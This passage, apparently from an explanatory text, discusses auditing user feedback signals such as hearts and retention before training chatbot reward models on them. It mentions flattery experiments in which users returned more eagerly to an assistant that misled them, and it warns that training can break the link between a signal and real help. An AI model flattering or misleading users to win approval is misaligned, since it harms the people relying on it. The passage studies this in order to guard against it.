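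Han and colleagues ran this kind of check before choosing hearts as their signal. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. Retention is a doubtful measure of whether the chatbot helped them, though, because people in the flattery experiments were also more eager to return to the assistant that misled them. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict.

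Han and colleagues measured the link between hearts and retention before they trained on hearts, and training can break such a link. In the shopping study, first ratings were informative about one assistant but not the other, although both had the same kind of customers and products. A developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each round of training. The audit also needs more than one outcome, because an assistant can solve people's problems and still drive them away, as the simulated results in *UXBench Pro* suggested.

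Even a good audit misses problems that appear after it is done. A follow-up after a month would catch the wrong television but not the tax mistake about the kiln. To find mistakes like that, paying an accountant to read a few hundred tax conversations would be quicker than waiting for letters from the tax office.
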